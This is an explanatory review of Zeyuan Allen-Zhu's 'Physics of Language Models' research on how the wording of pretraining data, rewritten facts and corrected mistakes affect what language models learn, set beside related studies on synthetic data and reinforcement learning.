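# Zeyuan Allen-Zhu on data augmentation and synthetic data in pretraining

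## What Allen-Zhu claims about pretraining data

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu is a computer scientist who works on the theory of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2023 he has published a series of papers called "Physics of Language Models", many of them with Yuanzhi Li, in which he trains small models on artificial text and examines what they have learned. In the papers on training data, he argues that the form in which a fact or skill appears during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, determines whether the model can use it later. If the form is wrong, he holds, the shorter training that follows usually can't fix the problem.

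Allen-Zhu studied physics at Tsinghua University, earned his doctorate at MIT in 2015 and was a principal researcher at Microsoft Research before joining FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, according to Yale FDS's speaker biography *Zeyuan Allen-Zhu* and the Institute for Advanced Study's *Zeyuan Allen-Zhu*. In his newest paper, Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026), he gives his affiliation as Allen-Zhu Research and thanks FAIR, where he ran the experiments.

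### Tokens, pretraining and later training

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers begin pretraining with random weights (the model's adjustable numbers, also called parameters). They then run the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights after each batch to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The model learns whatever helps it predict text, which is why the wording of that text could matter. In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) give the example of a model that correctly completes "Abraham Lincoln was born in" but fails to answer "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" They use "knowledge extraction" to mean answering a question about a fact that appeared in training only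 in another form.

Fine-tuning is later training of a pretrained model on a smaller and more specific set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of them: where a layer used to multiply its input by a matrix W, it now multiplies by W + BA, and only the two thin matrices B and A can change. Take a matrix of 768 by 768, the width of the basic models in Part 3.1. W holds 589,824 weights, and a LoRA addition of rank 8 holds 12,288, about 2% as many. LoRA is cheap for that reason, and for the same reason it limits how far the model can move from where pretraining left it. (Allen-Zhu and Li were both among the authors of the original LoRA paper, by Edward Hu and colleagues, so their doubts about it are not an outsider's.)

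Continued pretraining trains all the weights on a large amount of new text and takes an amount of compute comparable to pretraining. It is technically the same operation as full fine-tuning, but with far more data.

Allen-Zhu also relies on probes, which are simple classifiers, often linear, trained on a model's internal states to show what information those states hold. For example, a researcher might test whether a probe can recover a person's birth city from the model's state just after it has processed the person's name. If the probe succeeds, the information is already present at the name. If it fails even though the model still reproduces the biography word for word, the model has stored the fact in a way that depends on the surrounding text.

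### Three recommendations

In Part 3.1, Allen-Zhu and Li advise rewriting important but rare facts so that the pretraining data state each one several times, in different words or in a different order. They call this knowledge augmentation. Facts about famous people already appear in varied forms because many people write about them. For other facts, Allen-Zhu and Li suggest rewriting with a small auxiliary model, the size of Llama-7B or smaller, which need not have learned the facts itself. They also advise including question-answer data in pretraining instead of saving all of it for fine-tuning. They base this advice on experiments with invented biographies, in which models could memorise a biography given in one fixed wording and still fail to answer questions about it.

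In Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Tian Ye, Zicheng Xu, Li and Allen-Zhu recommend pretraining on worked solutions that include mistakes, with each wrong step followed immediately by a signal to go back and then the right step. They call this retry data. Ordinary text contains little of it, because people delete the errors they notice before publishing. On artificial maths problems, models pretrained on retry data reasoned more accurately than models pretrained on the same number of tokens without errors. This eases the worry that a model trained to predict the next token will learn to predict the errors too.

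In Part 3.3 (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li recommend starting each training text with a domain tag, such as wikipedia.org, to help the model tell knowledge-rich sources from junk data, whose facts are not worth storing. ML Anthology's *Allen-Zhu, Zeyuan* lists Li as the only co-author and gives ICLR 2025 as the venue of both this paper and Part 2.2.

The papers differ on whether training can add later what pretraining left out. In Part 3.1 the claim is close to absolute: without augmentation, fine-tuning on questions did not make the knowledge in the biographies extractable, whatever the model size or settings. Ye and colleagues found that LoRA failed to teach error correction to a model pretrained on clean solutions, but that full fine-tuning succeeded, given enough retry data. They regard that much fine-tuning as continued pretraining. By Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu describes adding a skill late as "costly,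 though not impossible", and he acknowledges evidence that prolonged reinforcement learning (training by reward, after pretraining) can extend what a model is able to reason about. The defensible claim is therefore that a developer can often still add what the pretraining data lacked, but with enough extra effort that including it at the start would have been better.

### Why he works with artificial data

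When a model trained on internet data answers a question about Lincoln's birthplace, it may have extracted the fact from a biography, or its training data may have included a quiz page with the same question and answer. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that nobody can tell from the outside which happened, and that filtering does not solve the problem. Even if one deleted every copy of the question and retrained the model, the data might still contain a variant, such as a French translation or an ungrammatical version.

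The experimenters use a program to invent 100,000 people and write their biographies, so they know exactly which facts the training data contains, in what wording, how often, and whether it also includes questions about them.

This is one case of a general method that Allen-Zhu described in a tutorial at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML); its abstract is ICML's *Physics of Language Models*. He divides intelligence into separate abilities, such as language structure, knowledge and reasoning, and builds artificial pretraining data for each. He then trains models from scratch, varying the amount, type, difficulty or format of the data while holding the rest fixed, and uses probes to examine what happened inside them. His stated aim is to find "universal laws of all LLMs" (large language models), rather than facts about one version of GPT or Llama.

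Low cost is a large part of the appeal of artificial data. A run takes Allen-Zhu between about 10 and 128 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. Pretraining a model of 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of real text takes about 40,000 processor hours on a newer chip and costs roughly $100,000, which is too expensive to repeat fifty times to test the effect of a change in sentence order.

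### Whether small experiments predict large ones

The price of all this control is distance from real training. Real data mix thousands of skills, most of them thinly represented, and real models are far larger. Allen-Zhu's fullest answer is in Part 4.1, where Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, compares model architectures (the wiring of the network) and not data. He compares his tasks to the frictionless planes of physics and to Galileo's experiment at the tower of Pisa. There are five of them:

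| Task | Ability | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Reasoning depth | Follow a chain of links through a shuffled list for up to 16 steps, without writing the steps down |
| Brevo | Reasoning breadth | List everything on which a given item depends, in a valid order |
| Capo | Knowledge capacity | Store facts from invented biographies, scored in bits per parameter |
| Mano | Knowledge manipulation | Evaluate nested arithmetic modulo 23 from memorised tables |
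| Lano | Language structure | Produce sentences that obey an artificial grammar full of local ambiguity |

Allen-Zhu argues that ordinary academic experiments cannot reliably compare architectures. At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, rival architectures often differ by about 2 percentage points on standard benchmarks, while changing the random starting weights or the data order can move a score by 2 to 4 points. On reasoning, no model at that scale does better than guessing. He attributes most failures in complex reasoning to the data, because current corpora contain few examples of multi-step reasoning amid a large amount of simpler text. Artificial data contain many such examples at every level of difficulty, so he thinks they resemble the corpora developers may have once they select or generate data better. An architecture that learns a skill fastest from artificial data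 may therefore also learn it fastest from those future corpora. He cautions that, throughout the series, a model that fails a task within a fixed training budget has learned slowly and might have succeeded with longer training.

Part 4.2 tests Allen-Zhu's predictions by pretraining 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of real text. It appeared in November 2026, though he had released the code and results by December 2025. The main prediction was about Canon layers, small additions that mix each token's internal state with those of the three tokens before it. In artificial tasks, these layers had allowed models below 100 million parameters to follow chains of reasoning two to four times as long. At academic scale, the benefit had been barely distinguishable from noise. In the large runs, Canon layers helped in every matched comparison, and at 8 billion parameters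 the model with them reached the plain model's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about 28% fewer tokens. Allen-Zhu had also predicted that a simple kind of linear model (one that compresses its input into a fixed-size memory) would catch up with a more elaborate kind once both had Canon layers, and it did, to within 0.3 points on the benchmark average.

This result supports the method, because the small experiments showed a difference that an experiment using much more compute had missed, and the prediction could have failed. But the prediction was about architectures. All 64 models trained on the same corpus, so comparing them doesn't test rewriting, retry data or domain tags. The general credibility of the approach gives those recommendations some support, but they still need tests of their own.

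Allen-Zhu also concludes from the same runs that developers should mix simple reasoning examples into pretraining well before the trillionth token, rather than save them for mid-training (a late phase of continued pretraining) or fine-tuning. He gave each model three people's birth years, then three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of one of the newcomers. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%, and nearly every model scored within 5 points of that. Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers (the standard architecture) did better, at about 50%, and most of their lead disappeared when he scattered 500 tokens of unrelated text among the statements. These were base models, tested before any later training and far below the scale of leading systems, so their scores don't show what current chatbots can do.

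His claim about timing goes further than his evidence. None of the 64 runs included such examples early or late to test whether timing mattered. The Part 2.2 result he relies on is also partly evidence against the claim, since continued pretraining did succeed there. He presents the claim as a belief, and that seems appropriate.

### Synthetic data as instrument and as ingredient

Synthetic data, meaning text that a program or a model produced, has two uses in this work. The invented biographies and the five tasks of Part 4.1 are for experiments. The facts in the biographies, such as where 100,000 imaginary people went to university, aren't meant to improve a commercial model. Wikipedia articles that a small model has reworded in several ways, by contrast, are added to a real model's training data because their content is worth learning.

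Ye and colleagues hope to learn from their artificial maths problems how to prepare and use synthetic data, since commercial developers already train on it. They explicitly make no claim that the problems can directly help to build future models. They do still conclude that practical pretraining should include retry data, in which an error is followed immediately by its correction. This recommendation applies to the format, not to the problems themselves. Whether a format that helps with program-generated problems also helps in a general pretraining corpus is a separate empirical question.

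There is at least some evidence at scale that rewriting helps. Nemotron-CC, the Nvidia corpus on which Allen-Zhu trained his 64 models, combines quality filtering with rewriting by language models. He describes the rewriting as an application of the knowledge augmentation that he and Li "first discovered and proposed" in Part 3.1. (In Part 3.1 itself, he and Li are more modest. They credit earlier work with observing that augmented pretraining data help, and claim as new the account of where the model then stores the knowledge.) He cites Nvidia's own comparison of models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. The model trained on Nemotron-CC averaged 60.1 on ten benchmarks, against 57.0 for DCLM and 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu, two corpora whose makers filtered heavily but did not rewrite. The gap is large for a change of data alone, but it does not isolate the effect of rewriting,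 because the three corpora also differ in how their makers chose the text. The invented biographies make it possible to test rewording by itself, by holding the facts fixed and changing only the wording.

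## Rewriting facts so that a model can answer questions about them

In Part 3.1, Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of their 100,000 invented people a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the city of the employer's headquarters. A program drew the first five independently at random, so none helps predict another, while the employer determines the sixth. The program then wrote each person a six-sentence biography of about 73 tokens, picking each sentence from roughly 50 templates. For example, one biography opens with "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and then calls her "she" while giving her other attributes (Princeton, MIT, Communications, Meta Platforms and Menlo Park). In the basic version, each person has one biography, and the attributes always come in that order.

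Allen-Zhu and Li trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters from scratch on everyone's biographies and nothing else, going through the whole set about 540 times. They then fine-tuned it on six questions about each of 50,000 people, half of the total, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested it on the same questions about the other half and counted only exact answers. Fine-tuning had given the model practice with the question format but included no questions about the people in the test, so the model could only get those answers from the biographies.

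The model mostly failed on the test questions, averaging 9.7%, even though it had memorised the biographies almost perfectly. During pretraining it predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li tried a range of LoRA sizes, and full fine-tuning with six combinations of settings. The fully fine-tuned models got nearly every question right for the people whose questions they had trained on, but generally did worse than the LoRA models on everyone else. A model with 682 million parameters, pretrained for 1,350 passes over the data, also failed. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results from later work with 20 million people and models of up to a billion parameters.

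The abstract gives the accuracy without rewriting as 0%, which overstates a real failure. The model got 33% of birth dates right, which can't be luck with 67,200 possible dates. The other five attributes averaged about 5%, and one of them is partly guessable, since always answering New York for the employer's city would be right 13.7% of the time. The model did better on birth dates because the birth date was the only attribute that always came directly after the name.

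### Changing the wording and the order

Allen-Zhu and Li next changed the pretraining text and kept the facts, the model and the fine-tuning method the same.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Accuracy on the tested half |
|---|---|
| One, attributes in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, attributes in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
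| Five wordings, each in its own random order | 96.6% |

The number of training steps stayed the same, so a model given five biographies per person trained on each one about 108 times instead of 540. Anya's employer appeared about as often as before, but in more varied text. Repeating the full name in place of "she" also raised accuracy, and adding French translations brought it to about 40%.

The shuffling behind the 4.4% result still leaves Anya with only one biography, in one order, though that order differs from the order in other people's biographies. Each fact about her appears in only one setting, so the shuffling doesn't work as augmentation. The birth date also no longer follows the name in every biography, so the model probably lost the one attribute it had been able to extract.

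Order matters so much because a model can use any of the preceding text to predict the next token. A standard biography gives the birth date, birth city, university and major before the employer. The date and city alone have 13.4 million possible combinations, enough to identify almost any of the 100,000 people without the name. The model can therefore learn that someone born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton who went to MIT works for Meta, and predict the biography without error. But a question about Anya's employer contains her name and none of those details.

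Allen-Zhu and Li tested this explanation by probing the pretrained model for all six attributes at six points in each biography, one just before each attribute. They trained a small change to the input embeddings along with the probes. With one standard biography per person, the probe for the employer scored about 2% until the point just before the biography named the employer, where it jumped to nearly 100%. With five reworded and reordered biographies per person, it scored 99.9% at the first of the six points, before the biography had given any attribute. They also probed the model for the attributes after showing it only a person's name. Across all versions of the data, the probes' accuracy on this test closely tracked the fine-tuned model's accuracy in answering questions.

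That last result is a correlation across differently trained models. But the explanation also accounts for the 33% on birth dates and the large effect of shuffling, and I know of no simpler one that covers all three.

Rewriting does not remove every such shortcut. In one version, the sentence about the employer always came before the one about the employer's city, while the wording and the order of the pairs varied. The probes predicted the city much better once the employer had appeared, which suggests that the model had partly tied Menlo Park to Meta rather than to Anya.

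### Facts that need no rewriting of their own

Two further experiments show that a model can extract a fact that appears in only one wording in its training data. In mixed training, Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about half of the people in pretraining from the start, alongside everyone's standard biographies. Accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6% without any rewriting. On a second, more natural set of biographies written by the language model Llama, accuracy reached 77.7%.

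The model first learned the answers to the training questions, then the biographies of the same people, and only much later the facts about everyone else. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass the test. Questions made up 80% of the training tokens, and a higher share gave better results. By comparison, they note, the original Llama drew 2% of its tokens from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The experiment supports putting some questions into pretraining, but it doesn't show how much a realistic share would help.

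The other experiment added 100,000 "celebrities", new people with five reworded and reordered biographies each. The original people kept one biography each, in a random order. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only, and its accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. On the Llama-written biographies, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Fine-tuning on questions about half of the original people made almost no difference, so the gain came from the celebrities' biographies in pretraining. Probes showed that the model now also tied the original people's attributes more directly to their names. The varied text about celebrities had apparently taught the model a way of storing facts that it then used for other people.

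The biographies had to be in a similar format, however, and the gain shrank when the celebrities' biographies came in shuffled order and the others' in the standard order. Ordinary text did not help. When half of the pretraining text came from WikiBook, a collection of Wikipedia articles and books, the model still did poorly on questions about the Llama-written biographies.

Rewriting rare facts is therefore less urgent than you might think from the 9.7% figure. Real pretraining data also include celebrities, and text about well-known chemists may help a model answer questions about a little-known chemist who has only one short biography. The case for rewriting is strongest when all documents of a certain type share a single format, as with a company's internal records.

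Even full rewriting does not let a model answer every question. In Part 3.2 (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li asked for the name of the person with given attributes. Accuracy stayed near zero even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Five shuffled biographies per person did not help, and neither did mixed training. Accuracy improved only when the pretraining text gave some attributes before the name, for example by moving "The person's name is Anya Briar Forger" to the end. All the other rewrites started with the name, so the model had been trained only to go from the name to the facts. A developer who wants a model to answer in both directions has to write training text in both orders.

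### Whether fine-tuning comes too late

Allen-Zhu and Li found that fine-tuning a model on questions about other people did not make the facts in Anya's biography extractable. They did not test fine-tuning on new wordings of her biography, so their experiment supports a narrower claim than their statement that dealing with the problem during fine-tuning is "often too late".

Yang, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, tried rewriting texts for a model that had already finished pretraining. They took 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, and had GPT-4 list the people, things and ideas in each, then write passages on how pairs and triples of these were related in the text. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 for every original token, on which they continued the pretraining of Llama 3 8B. They then tested the model on 4,609 four-choice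 questions about the texts, without access to the texts themselves. Its accuracy rose from 39.49% to 56.22%, where guessing would score 25%. Training on the original texts alone gave 38.15%, slightly below the model's score before this training.

Rewriting facts after pretraining can therefore work. It took a lot of new text per fact, but very little compared with the roughly 15 trillion tokens of pretraining, so this continued pretraining takes far less compute than a second pretraining run. The gain did not depend on GPT-4's superior knowledge, either. When Yang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write the passages, accuracy started lower but grew at the same rate as they added text. They did not compare late rewriting with the same rewriting done from the start, so the effect of waiting remains unmeasured.

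Plain paraphrases did much less well in their experiment, and adding more soon brought little further benefit. Five rewordings and reorderings were nearly enough in Part 3.1, but that test covered single facts that the biography states outright, such as Anya's employer. Many questions about a short story require the reader to connect several parts of it. Passages about relations supply those connections, while a paraphrase mostly repeats what the text already puts side by side.

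Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, challenge the claim more directly, because they fine-tuned on questions and did no rewriting. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model already pretrained on ordinary text, to memorise invented facts, each written as a name, a made-up token standing for the relation, and the answer. "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", for instance, meant that Cody Ross is Gene Finley's mother. The model made 20 passes over 100 such facts for each of five relations. They then fine-tuned it for one pass on 50 facts per relation, using a single ordinary phrasing of the question. Accuracy on facts left out of the fine-tuning reached 0.76, whereas the model had averaged 0.36 on ordinary phrasings after memorisation alone. Seven other models, of up to 14 billion parameters, also improved substantially.

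A model can therefore sometimes answer questions about a fact it memorised in only one fixed form. This is consistent with Part 3.1, because in this format the answer comes almost directly after the name. The model has no birth date or university to rely on instead of the name, and each fact is in the same position as Anya's birth date, which Part 3.1's model could partly extract. Qwen's earlier pretraining may also have helped, much as the celebrities did, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li cite work by Jiang and colleagues that confirmed their findings on an already pretrained Llama-7B.

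Wu and colleagues also raised the model's accuracy on reversed questions from 0 to 0.26. After the model had memorised who was whose mother, they fine-tuned it on the reverse relation for some of the pairs. The resulting accuracy is still poor, but better than the near-zero scores in Part 3.2.

These experiments suggest that fine-tuning on questions fails when the model can recall a fact only when given details that the question doesn't mention. It can succeed when the model can recall the fact from the name alone. New text about the fact can help even after pretraining.

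### Rewriting in real pretraining

*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), the technical report on a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes the closest large-scale test. The team trained an early checkpoint of the model on Wikipedia text in three ways, then measured its accuracy on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Accuracy was 23.76% after ten passes over the original text, 27.39% after ten passes over a single rewritten version, and 28.94% after one pass over ten different rewrites.

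This does measure recall of facts, and the ranking is what Part 3.1 would predict, but the sizes of the gains fit less well. About 70% of the total gain came with the first rewrite, repeated ten times in the same words. Varying the wording added only 1.55 points. The rewriting model may simply have made the text clearer, or the checkpoint may already have been trained on many of these facts from other sources, which would leave less to gain from varied wording. The team rewrote each text at most twice in the other large collections where it applied the method.

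In *MAGA*, Hao, Shen and Li (2025) of ByteDance tested a broader kind of rewriting. A small model rewrote each document for five combinations of genre and audience, such as a first-aid guide for medical students, which expanded 195 billion tokens of web text to 770 billion. They then pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens, with and without the new text. Adding it raised the average score on a set of mostly general benchmarks from 41.15 to 43.4, and the score on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, from 4.95 to 20.42. Rewording may not explain all of that large TriviaQA gain, because Hao and colleagues allowed the rewrites to include information that the original lacked.

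Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared many ways of rewriting web pages. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, usually half rewritten and half original, and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks of general ability. Models trained on the best ordinary web text scored 13.77. Those trained with pages restated in the style of Wikipedia scored 13.14, while those trained with pages turned into tables with a question and answer scored up to 17.18. Several of these benchmarks supply the passage that contains the answer, so the average is a poor measure of whether a model can recall a given fact. Restating a page once is also a much weaker treatment than stating it in five ways.

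Their results do support Allen-Zhu and Li's advice that a small model can do the rewriting. For most prompts, using a rewriting model larger than about a billion parameters didn't help. Variety mattered too. Models trained on maths problems written by SmolLM2 did better than models trained on those written by a Qwen 3 model of the same size, even though Qwen 3 followed the instructions every time and SmolLM2 gave a complete solution in only 68% of cases. SmolLM2 rarely repeated itself, whereas 115 of Qwen 3's 1,000 sampled outputs opened with identical text.

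## Training on mistakes followed by corrections

Unlike the experiments with biographies, which concern facts, Part 2.2 concerns the skill of abandoning a wrong step in the middle of a solution and taking the right one. Ye, Xu, Li and Allen-Zhu used a program to write maths problems in which quantities depend on one another. In a shortened version of one problem, each dance studio has 17 daypacks and each film studio has 13 messenger bags. The number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers. Each film studio has 12 more daypacks than the sum of its messenger bags and Central High's film studios. The question is how many daypacks each film studio has. All arithmetic is modulo 23 (only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts), which keeps the sums easy.

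A solution works out one quantity per step. Here is one with a single inserted mistake:

1. Daypacks per dance studio: 17.
2. Daypacks per film studio: [BACK].
3. Messenger bags per film studio: 13.
4. Film studios at Central High: 17 + 13 = 7.
5. Daypacks per film studio: 12 + 13 + 7 = 9.

Step 2 starts to compute a quantity that depends on two others, neither of which has been computed yet. The [BACK] marker cancels this step, and step 3 computes a quantity that the model already has what it needs to compute. Ye and colleagues chose this kind of mistake because it was the most common one made on these problems by their own models and by GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024.

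Allen-Zhu and his coauthors trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on a constant supply of new problems. Medium problems took up to 15 operations in training and 23 in the tests, and hard problems took up to 21 and 32, respectively. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

### Noticing a mistake and correcting it

The internal state of a model trained only on correct solutions already contains some information about its mistakes. Ye and colleagues used a probe to test whether this state, just after the model had named a quantity, showed that the model could compute that quantity next. The probe was right 99% of the time over all quantities, but it detected about 60% of the model's real mistakes.

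Ye and colleagues explain why a model would begin a step that its own internal state marks as wrong. Before naming a quantity, the model has to consider every candidate at once. After naming one, it can attend to what that quantity depends on, but by then it cannot delete what it has written.

They next tried deleting each step the probe flagged and having the model generate another at random, up to ten times per solution. On the hardest medium problems, this raised accuracy only from 78% to about 80%. Beam search, which keeps several candidate solutions and picks the most probable, did no better even with 32 candidates.

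Ye and colleagues conclude that detecting errors is easy and that correcting them is a separate skill. Correction does seem to be a separate skill, but detection is harder than they suggest. When they replaced the probe with a program that recognised every mistake, the same random regeneration helped much more, so a good part of the shortfall came from mistakes the probe missed. Telling whether a quantity is ready to compute is easy in typical cases but considerably harder in the cases that mislead the model.

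### Pretraining on corrected mistakes

To make retry data, the program inserted a wrong quantity and a [BACK] marker before each step with a fixed probability, the retry rate. After inserting a mistake, it drew again, so two mistakes in a row were possible. At a retry rate of 0.5, accuracy on the hardest medium problems rose from 78% to about 94%. The models trained on the same number of tokens, and since mistakes make solutions longer, the model with retry data reached this accuracy after training on fewer problems. Averaged over 30 tests of varying difficulty, the score rose from 91.8 without mistakes to 93.3 at a rate of 0.05, 96.2 at 0.2 and 97.5 at 0.5.

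Training on mistakes followed by corrections teaches a model what to do after a mistake without making it err more often, because each correct step remains more likely than any wrong one. Suppose that at some point in a solution two quantities are ready to compute and eight are not. At a retry rate of 0.5, each of the two correct choices has a probability of 25%, and each of the eight wrong ones about 6%. A model that has learned these probabilities perfectly and always writes the most probable continuation will pick a correct step every time.

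The counts of [BACK] markers are consistent with this. At a rate of 0.2, a 15-step training solution contains nearly four mistakes on average, yet the trained model retried fewer than 0.3 times per problem. The model trained at a rate of 0.5 retried two to four times. Ye and colleagues also tried masking the mistakes, so that the model was not trained to predict the wrong steps. This made almost no difference to accuracy (97.7 against 97.5 at a rate of 0.5), so a developer can use such data without changing the training procedure.

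Allen-Zhu and Li had found something similar in Part 1 of the series (2023), where they trained models on strings of symbols from an artificial grammar. They gave each model the beginning of a string with about 15% of its symbols replaced at random, and checked whether its continuation would have been valid after the original beginning. Models pretrained on clean strings succeeded about 30% of the time. Models pretrained with some corrupted strings succeeded 60% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of corruption, and corrupting a tenth of the strings was enough. The pretraining data contained no corrections. The models had learned to produce both clean and corrupted text, and after a corrupted beginning they kept making mistakes unless they were made to favour the most probable symbols.

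### False mistakes as a substitute

Real worked solutions don't list which quantities can't be computed yet. Ye and colleagues therefore tested a substitute that requires no understanding of the problem. They copied the name of a quantity from a later step, inserted it early, and canceled it with [BACK]. Some of these insertions aren't actually mistakes. In the example above, the program might insert the messenger bags before step 3 and cancel them, although the model could have computed them at that point.

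At a rate of 0.1, this crude method averaged 95.5, slightly better than genuine mistakes at the same rate (94.9). At 0.5 it averaged 74.6, far below the 91.8 of a model trained on no mistakes. The likely reason is that false mistakes teach the model to abandon good steps. This does little harm at a low rate, when the other inserted mistakes still discourage the model from skipping ahead, but it does more harm at a high rate. Anyone adapting the method to real solutions would have to find the safe rate by experiment.

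### Adding the skill after pretraining

Ye and colleagues also took models pretrained on error-free solutions and trained them further on retry data, at a rate of 0.2.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Error-free solutions only | 91.8 |
| Error-free, then LoRA on retry data (14 settings) | 85.2 to 92.9 |
| Error-free, then continued pretraining on as many tokens of retry data | 96.9 |
| Retry data from the start | 96.2 |

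LoRA added at most about one point, and with small additions it made the model worse. On the medium problems, the LoRA runs used as many tokens as pretraining had, so a shortage of data did not cause the poor results. They may be partly due to Ye and colleagues applying LoRA only to the embeddings and two of the matrices in each attention layer, which left the other weights fixed.

Continued pretraining worked, but it doubled the total number of training tokens. Ye and colleagues report that it was no better than training on retry data throughout for the same total. The skill can therefore be added later, but both of these methods took a lot of training. It is unclear how much full fine-tuning would have been enough, because every full fine-tuning run used as many tokens as the original pretraining, about 39 billion for the medium problems.

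Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, fine-tuned existing models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on data in much the same format, using four-digit multiplication and small sudokus. A fifth of the training solutions contained inserted errors, each followed by a statement that the step was wrong and then the right step. Compared with fine-tuning on clean solutions, this improved multiplication little or not at all, but improved sudoku by roughly 10 percentage points for two of the three models.

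Their explanation differs from Ye's. On multiplication, the fine-tuned Gemma 3 model recognised 83% of inserted errors but only 20% of errors a model had made itself. The inserted errors were realistic, since the program that produced them could reproduce 99% of a sample of Gemma's real errors digit for digit. But they appeared in different contexts, because a program inserts errors at random places, whereas a model errs where something in the problem misleads it. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of the real errors but corrected only 40% of them, and often repeated the wrong step.

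If Wu, Kapur and colleagues are right, inserted mistakes might cause trouble no matter how early in training they appear. Ye's math problems may have been an exception because a single rule identifies every mistake in them: the step needs a quantity that the solution has not computed. No such rule identifies arithmetic mistakes. This is a reason for caution about extending the 94% result to mathematics in general, and also for training a model on its own mistakes.

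### Whether reinforcement learning creates the skill

Part 2.2 did not try reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own mistakes. The best-known example is R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which was trained directly from a pretrained model, with no training on worked solutions in between. For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions, and a program scored them, mainly on whether the final answer was right. Training then made the model more likely to produce the solutions that scored above the group's average. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The solutions grew longer, and at one point in training the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often as it rechecked its steps. DeepSeek-AI presents this rechecking as a skill that emerged from the right incentives without being taught.

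If rewarding right answers teaches models to correct themselves, pretraining data doesn't need to include mistakes followed by corrections, and Allen-Zhu's advice is out of date.

The other reading is that reinforcement learning strengthened something the model already did. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 maths questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from, and found that it already wrote "wait" and "aha" and rechecked its work. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Essential AI (2025) inserted errors into chains of reasoning and found that models could recover from some of them early in pretraining, and from more as it continued. Such behaviour is rare without further training. In *From Emergence to Control* (2025), pretrained models reflected spontaneously in about 0.6% of their answers to a set of maths problems.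 But reinforcement learning can strengthen a rare behaviour if the behaviour sometimes appears in a solution that earns a reward.

The most thorough tracing is by Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*. In 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from pretrained models that almost never wrote "wait", accuracy on a standard maths test rose by a median of 42.9 points. But the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of them, and similar phrases such as "hold on" did not replace it. They also followed OLMo-3, whose developers released its intermediate stages. "Wait" occurred at most 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the first stage of pretraining and 4 times after mid-training, which included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then raised the figure to about 12.7.

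This is strong evidence that the habit of writing "wait" usually comes from the data. It is weaker evidence about self-correction, because a model can change course without writing "wait" or anything similar. Explicit retrying may also matter less than Ye's results in Part 2.2 suggest, since accuracy can rise by more than 40 points with hardly any visible self-correction. Liu and colleagues likewise found that R1-Zero's answers with more self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

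Neither reading covers every case. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models of 100 million parameters on problems much like Ye's, with up to 10 operations. They then measured whether a model could solve a problem at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, slightly beyond the pretraining range, enabled models to solve problems they could not solve before. On problems within the range, it only made the first attempt more reliable. When the problems came in a different setting (say, a school instead of a zoo), reinforcement learning failed if that setting had made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, and worked if it had made up about 1% or more. In these experiments, reinforcement learning could extend only abilities that the model had begun to learn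 in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue did not study error correction separately.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, come closest to a causal test of self-correction. They gave two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen, which already checked its work and backtracked, reached about 60% accuracy, while Llama, which rarely did either, reached about 30%. After brief fine-tuning on examples that included backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen under the same reinforcement learning. Examples with wrong final answers worked equally well, but examples with meaningless filler in place of the reasoning did not help.

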